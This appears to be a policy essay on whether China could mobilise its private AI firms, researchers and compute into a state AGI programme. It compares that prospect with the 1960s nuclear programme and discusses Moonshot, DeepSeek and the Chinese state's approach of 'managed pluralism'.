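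The difficulty is paying repeatedly for new compute. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. An AI cluster falls behind the frontier within months, whereas a bomb from 1964 could still deter an enemy years later. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept up because rising revenue and investors' expectations of more have paid for ever larger amounts of compute. A Chinese programme without customers would have to ask the finance ministry for a much bigger sum each year, without a result as clear as a nuclear test to justify the previous one.

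Customers also contribute to research by using AI. Wu Yongming argues that AI can't improve itself indefinitely from a fixed stock of data, which contains only what people have already expressed, and that it has to learn from use in the physical world. Robots are the clearest example because every machine working in a warehouse produces records that no laboratory could afford to collect. If Wu is right, the leadership's preference for putting AI to use may be doing more to bring AGI closer than a secret laboratory would, even though sceptics take that preference as a sign that the leadership doesn't care about AGI.

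## Whether private AI firms and their researchers can be mobilized

Nearly everyone in China who has trained a frontier model works for a private company. A national AGI programme would need these people whichever route it chose and however many chips it had. The case for such a programme depends on the state being able to direct them and their employers without making them less productive, and on one team getting further than the half-dozen companies now competing.

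### Where the researchers trained

Most of the senior scientists who built the bomb had trained abroad, whereas DeepSeek has hired mostly within China. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. Only 24 percent had any tie to the United States, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year there. Their update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, covers 356 researchers across seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

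Foreign experience is more common among the leading researchers. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, the update counts only ten as having purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with an American affiliation average 4,108 citations each, more than any other group, though part of the recent rise in everyone's citations comes from the fame of DeepSeek's own papers. The update finds that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, but the sample favours that result because it includes only people who wrote papers with a company in Hangzhou.

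In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who in 2019 worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, three had gone to other countries and ten had moved to China. The ten included two start-up founders, two senior people at large technology companies and five professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot.

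Over the same period, fewer top Chinese researchers seem to have gone abroad. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the NeurIPS authors sampled in 2019 and 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Unlike in 1955, China probably has enough researchers to staff a national programme without bringing any home, but the state can no longer simply assign them to it.

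### Pay, job offers and permission to travel

In the 1960s, a physicist who received a transfer order reported on the date specified, for ordinary pay. A good AI researcher today can choose among employers. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes ByteDance and Tencent offering pay packages worth millions to win researchers from rivals. All the main laboratories are within a two-hour flight of each other, so changing jobs is easy. Foreign offers can be even higher. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

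The state could afford to compete on salary. Hiring 1,000 researchers for a national laboratory at 10 million yuan a year each would cost 10 billion yuan a year, less than 1 percent of what the government spends on science. The Shenzhen lithography project has already paid large signing bonuses. Shares are harder to match, because many AI researchers work for companies that are about to go public, and a state laboratory has no shares to give them. Paying a 28-year-old programmer fifty times as much as an academician at the same laboratory would also be awkward.

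Beijing has tried to attract people, but it has gone much further in restricting who can leave. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign graduates in science and technology come to China without a job offer. China had long restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned enterprises, according to 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. Since early 2026 leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have also faced restrictions. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. New border rules that took effect the same month allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes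 travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Officials had become more worried about losing people after Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the purchase.

These measures restore some of the conditions of the 1960s, but not the single employer, since a DeepSeek engineer who can't fly to San Francisco can still take a job at ByteDance. They also have a drawback that will take years to show. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious people may now decide whether to stay or go early in their careers, before they are considered important enough to stop. The 87 researchers who stayed in America also have a new reason not to follow Yang home. No published figures yet show whether more people are leaving or fewer are returning, so any estimate of the loss is a guess.

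The bigger danger for a national programme may be breaking up effective teams. The number of people credited on all of DeepSeek's main papers stayed at 31 between the two Hoover studies, even as the company added many new authors. A ministry that took the best five people from each of six companies would damage six teams to get 30 excellent researchers who had never trained a model together as a group.

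### The order of 1961, addressed to Moonshot

In July 1961 the Central Committee ordered engineers, schools and factories transferred from other ministries to the nuclear ministry. The AI company Moonshot is a good test case for a modern version of that order, because its money, customers and chips come from many places.

| | A factory that served the bomb programme | Moonshot in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
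| Who employs the staff | The state | A private company, which they can leave |
| Who owns it | The state | Founders, Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, China Mobile and investment funds |
| Who buys its products | The state | Users and businesses in China and abroad |
| What it works with | Chinese and Soviet machines | Nvidia chips |
| Price of taking it over | Nothing | About 330 billion yuan at its latest valuation |

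Identifying the staff would be the easiest part. The 1961 order named fewer than 250 people, and DeepSeek's seven papers have 356 authors in total. If Moonshot is even roughly similar, officials could quickly list the key people. To compel them to join, the state could use the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, which allows it to call on citizens and requisition private property once it has declared a mobilisation. But the law is meant for war or a comparable threat, and it entitles owners to compensation. Without such a declaration, Beijing would have to rely on pressure.

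If Beijing took over Moonshot, it would have to deal with private shareholders, which the nuclear ministry never had. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) values the company at $50 billion. In yuan, that is almost as much as the third round of the national chip fund. Beijing could pay less than the market price, or nothing, but Alibaba, Tencent and the country's venture investors, who also finance most of the other AI companies, would see how their investment had been treated.

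Even Moonshot's current owners disagree about who is owed what. Recurrent.ai, an AI software developer and Moonshot shareholder, has accused Yang and his chief technology officer of wrongdoing and demanded compensation, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026). In October the two sides were negotiating a settlement before Moonshot's planned Hong Kong listing.

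Foreign ownership is becoming less of an obstacle. Like many Chinese start-ups, Moonshot raised its early money through a Cayman Islands holding company that controlled the business in China. It now plans to close that company, buy back the early investors' shares and have them reinvest the money in its main Chinese company, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), which follows a Wall Street Journal report. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* connects the overhaul with new rules from Chinese regulators. Investors may still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland. Whether or not regulators intended it, the change would make Moonshot much easier to take over, because its owners would hold their shares under Chinese law.

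The customers would be harder to keep. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and contracts, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). By September the company was discussing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi and share the revenue. An American cloud company would be very unlikely to sign such a deal with a Chinese state AGI programme. Moonshot also hopes to raise up to $5 billion from a share sale, and the banks that were helping with it, Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America, would have to reconsider their involvement.

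Taking the last item, chips, would do the most immediate damage. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, notes that Moonshot trained its flagship model on Nvidia chips despite the American restrictions. Demand for Kimi K3 was already straining the company's computing capacity over the summer, so if the state took those chips, Moonshot would have to turn users away. The state could not seize any capacity that Moonshot rents abroad, and the foreign owner might cut off access once it learned that the state was the new customer.

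A complete transfer would therefore destroy much of what made the company worth taking. A smaller order would do less harm. Code and training methods, unlike a factory, can be copied, so the state could demand a copy of everything and borrow 30 engineers for a year while Moonshot went on selling Kimi. But the copy would be out of date within months, and the company would have good reason to keep its best engineers and send others.

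Beijing could frighten a company into obeying. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, who had just criticised the regulators in public, largely disappeared from view. The episode is good evidence that the Party can stop a private company from doing something. It is weaker evidence that the Party can make one invent something, because a frightened engineer can do exactly what the order requires and keep any better ideas to himself.

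### Is this already integration?

Johnson thinks the state has less left to do than the Moonshot example suggests. In June 2025 he described the ties between Beijing and companies like DeepSeek as "unambiguous state integration". He expected these companies to share data, follow public procurement standards and coordinate their research with state priorities in return for capital, contracts and official data.

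Part of his evidence is the Private Economy Promotion Law, which China adopted in April 2025. State media presented DeepSeek as an example of the innovative companies that could receive finance and support under it. But much of the law protects private companies. It limits arbitrary fees and requires fair compensation when the state takes private property for a public purpose. It also supports capable private companies that want to lead major national research tasks, but does not order them to do so. Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce such protections against the Politburo, but the law was written to reassure business owners, so it is weak evidence that the state has absorbed their companies.

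His other main example is a 2025 plan on intellectual property. He says it requires companies that join major state projects to contribute some of their intellectual property to national pools and accept centralised arbitration. The requirement might well deter companies from joining, but it does not cover work they do independently, which as far as anyone knows includes nearly all training of frontier models. Developers that already publish their model weights would also give up little, though they could lose more if they had to share their data and training methods.

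DeepSeek's second funding round is a better test, because state investors wanted something from a private AI company and had to accept its terms. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the partnership that holds the new stake. China Mobile's 7.65 percent of the partnership amounts to about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek, and China Telecom's share to about 0.5 percent. Liang's own company manages the partnership, although it has put in almost no money. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. Others asked for better conditions through their fund managers and were told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek screened the investors, rejected at least one that several funds had wanted to bring in, and gave the rest little information.

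Scattered ownership would also complicate a takeover. In July the luggage maker Anhui Korrun disclosed that a fund it had invested in held an indirect 0.8265 percent stake in DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). 杨 adds that the backers of another fund include a bubble tea chain and a gold mining company.

Events since June 2025 have nevertheless tended to support Johnson's view. They include the travel limits, the Manus decision, Moonshot's move onshore, and a much larger role for state investors in DeepSeek's second funding round than in its first. Gizmodo reported in September that the internet regulator was also investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

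All of these recent measures stop people, shares or data from leaving China. None is known to have changed what a company trains or how. Beijing has gained a great deal of power to keep its AI companies Chinese, but there is little sign so far that it uses this power to direct their research. The measures therefore don't amount to integration, although the same controls would be very useful if the government later decided to direct that research.

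### What rivalry has produced

If the state had chosen a champion early, it would probably have chosen the wrong one. In 2017 the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech recognition company iFlytek as a national AI team, and it added SenseTime, which specialises in computer vision, the following year. Of the five, only Alibaba is among the six developers that do most of China's frontier work today. The ministry assigned these companies subjects such as self-driving cars and medical imaging and was not trying to pick the best developer of language models, but nobody there knew in 2017 that language models would matter most.

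DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot did not exist until 2023. Since then, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have each led Chinese developers at some point on some measure. A commission that had put all its resources into DeepSeek after its success in January 2025 would have missed Moonshot's Kimi K3, or at best would have had to hope that Moonshot's team would produce the same model under DeepSeek's leadership.

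The nearest thing to a state-led alternative was Wu Dao 2.0, which the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led the work, was also a founder of Zhipu, and private companies soon overtook the academy. China's computer industry began in much the same way. Bequelin (2026) writes in *Shooting the Suns* that Wan Runnan, an engineer from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, started a private company called Stone in 1984. It quickly overtook the state's efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters, and its first big customers were ministries and state-owned enterprises.

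Lin argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. The description is persuasive, but it does not prove that rivalry caused the success. Chinese developers could also read American papers, buy Nvidia chips and compare their models with American ones, as a single national laboratory could have done. Stronger evidence for the role of rivalry is how often the best Chinese model has come from a company that few people expected.

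### What rivalry wastes

Lin is unenthusiastic about the competition he describes. The Chinese call it *neijuan*, or involution, which means competing ever harder for shrinking rewards. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 percent. More than 30 provincial-level governments back AI companies of their own, sometimes in each other's territory. Companies hire away rivals' researchers instead of training new ones.

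Low prices leave the developers with less to spend on research, and they already earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. But the government needs cheap models if it wants every factory and hospital to use AI. Although poaching is expensive for the company that loses someone, it spreads methods around the industry faster than a ministry could.

The most serious charge is that six companies, followed by Xiaomi and other newcomers, use scarce chips to train much the same model. If six equal programmes merged, the new one would have six times the compute of each old one. Epoch AI has estimated that leading developers increase the compute in their largest training runs by four to five times a year, so the merger would equal a little more than one year of that growth. This estimate is generous because ByteDance and Alibaba own far more compute than the start-ups and would gain less, and because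 chips from different owners and makers do not work well together.

A year's growth is a large gain for China, whose best models are three to ten months behind. But China could make that gain only once, while American companies would keep adding chips every month. The merged Chinese team would also have no domestic rival to expose its shortcomings.

Chinese companies also waste less than the number of separate training runs suggests, because most of them publish their models. Moonshot based the design of its 2025 model Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek's V3. The companies compete to release the best model, then build the next one on each other's results, which gives them some of the benefits of a merger without anyone having to manage one. This would stop if they followed American companies in keeping their best models closed, as Alibaba and ByteDance already do with some of theirs.

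Consolidation makes the most sense if progress comes to depend on a single training run too large for any one Chinese company. In that case, six good teams that each had a sixth of the necessary chips would all fail. Nothing yet shows that AI has reached that point, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came from a three-year-old start-up.

### The state builds the stage

An official Chinese slogan describes how to combine state direction with competition between companies: "the government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls this arrangement "managed pluralism". The state plans electricity, data centres, the chip industry and the supply of trained people, then invites companies to compete. Provinces and cities do the same on a smaller scale. Chinese chipmakers get early protection from procurement rules, tax breaks and informal advice to state-linked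 data centres to move away from Nvidia.

"Managed pluralism" describes the present arrangement better than "integration" or "free market". Under it, the state can spend heavily on AI without anyone in Beijing deciding what the next Kimi should look like. Yu also counts talent as part of what the state provides, through new university departments, quotas and compulsory AI lessons in schools. By Yu's figure, half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China.

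The slogan makes the division of work between government and firms sound tidier than it is. Pushing data centres towards Huawei's chips helps Huawei but hinders developers that would train faster on Nvidia's. The government also now decides whether the children of some people at these firms may go on holiday abroad. Managed pluralism has no deadline for AGI and no person responsible for reaching it, so it is not a crash programme either.

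The leadership has reason to be content with the current arrangement for now. *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026), an article in the government's English-language newspaper China Daily, claimed after the release of Kimi K3 that the gap with American models had "been largely closed". That was too optimistic, but officials who believe it will see little need to take over the company that developed the model.

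### Putting a company in charge

Some Chinese scholars want to run the new-type whole-nation system through companies. In their version, the state supplies a strategic need, long-term capital, industrial policy and protection from foreign pressure, and a leading AI company builds a network of suppliers, universities and customers around itself. If the arrangement works, the network eventually pays for its own improvement. They think the United States has an "implicit" national system of the same kind. In 2020, the economist Jia Genliang proposed a related "network-type" whole-nation system, in which government purchasing would create demand for core technologies.

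The current five-year plan moves official policy slightly in this direction by giving more control to companies that lead state tasks. Huawei's role in the Shenzhen lithography project shows that a private company can coordinate thousands of engineers for the state, including some from state institutes.

AI firms would be harder to mobilize than the firms that make mirrors and lasers for the Shenzhen machine, which do not compete with Huawei and so lose nothing by helping it. If Beijing put DeepSeek in charge of an AGI consortium, it would be asking Moonshot and Zhipu to hand their best ideas to a direct rival. They would probably join, because refusing would be unwise, but contribute as little as they could.

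Japan dealt with this problem in the late 1970s by limiting what rivals had to share. Its government brought five competing computer and electronics companies together for four years to work on the methods and equipment for making advanced chips. The companies then competed to sell the chips. Chinese developers could cooperate in the same way on software for Huawei's processors or on training across chips from several makers, since they all need both and neither is enough on its own to win customers. This would be a useful state project, though much more modest than building AGI.

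### The contractors who built other people's bombs

The best answer to these doubts is that Chinese scientists have done creative work under state command before. In the 1960s they found their own designs for an implosion bomb and a hydrogen bomb, and many worked with a devotion that money could not have bought. The programme also left them some room to disagree. In 1965 several groups of theorists at the weapons institute pursued different routes to the hydrogen bomb, and Yu Min's group, using a computer in Shanghai, found the one that worked. A national AGI programme could also keep rival teams, and some of today's researchers might join it gladly, particularly if they believed that China was in danger.

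That reply refutes the idea that people under state direction can't invent, but it is less helpful for judging what is lost when the state directs them. Nobody knows what Wang Chengshu would have discovered if the state had not changed her field three times, and the state could ignore that question because it wanted bombs more than physics. AI researchers already do the work the state wants, so moving them would be worthwhile only if it made them better at it.

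Private companies have served state programmes too. NASA spent most of the Apollo budget on contractors. During the Second World War the American government hired DuPont, a chemical company, to build and run the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. DuPont took a one-dollar fee and kept its shareholders, its managers and its other business. Its engineers insisted on building the first reactor with 2,004 fuel channels, although the physicists had asked for about 1,500. The reactor shut down soon after starting in September 1944 because a by-product was absorbing neutrons, and the extra channels let the operators add enough fuel to keep it running.

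A Chinese programme could copy this arrangement more easily than the order of 1961. The state could reserve a large block of chips, describe what it wanted and pay two or three companies to try. The companies would keep their staff, owners and customers. Beijing would give up some secrecy and a good deal of control, and it would have to write a specification for something that nobody can yet define. It would also need contractors willing to contradict it, as DuPont's engineers contradicted the physicists, and executives who need official permission to take their families abroad may find that harder.
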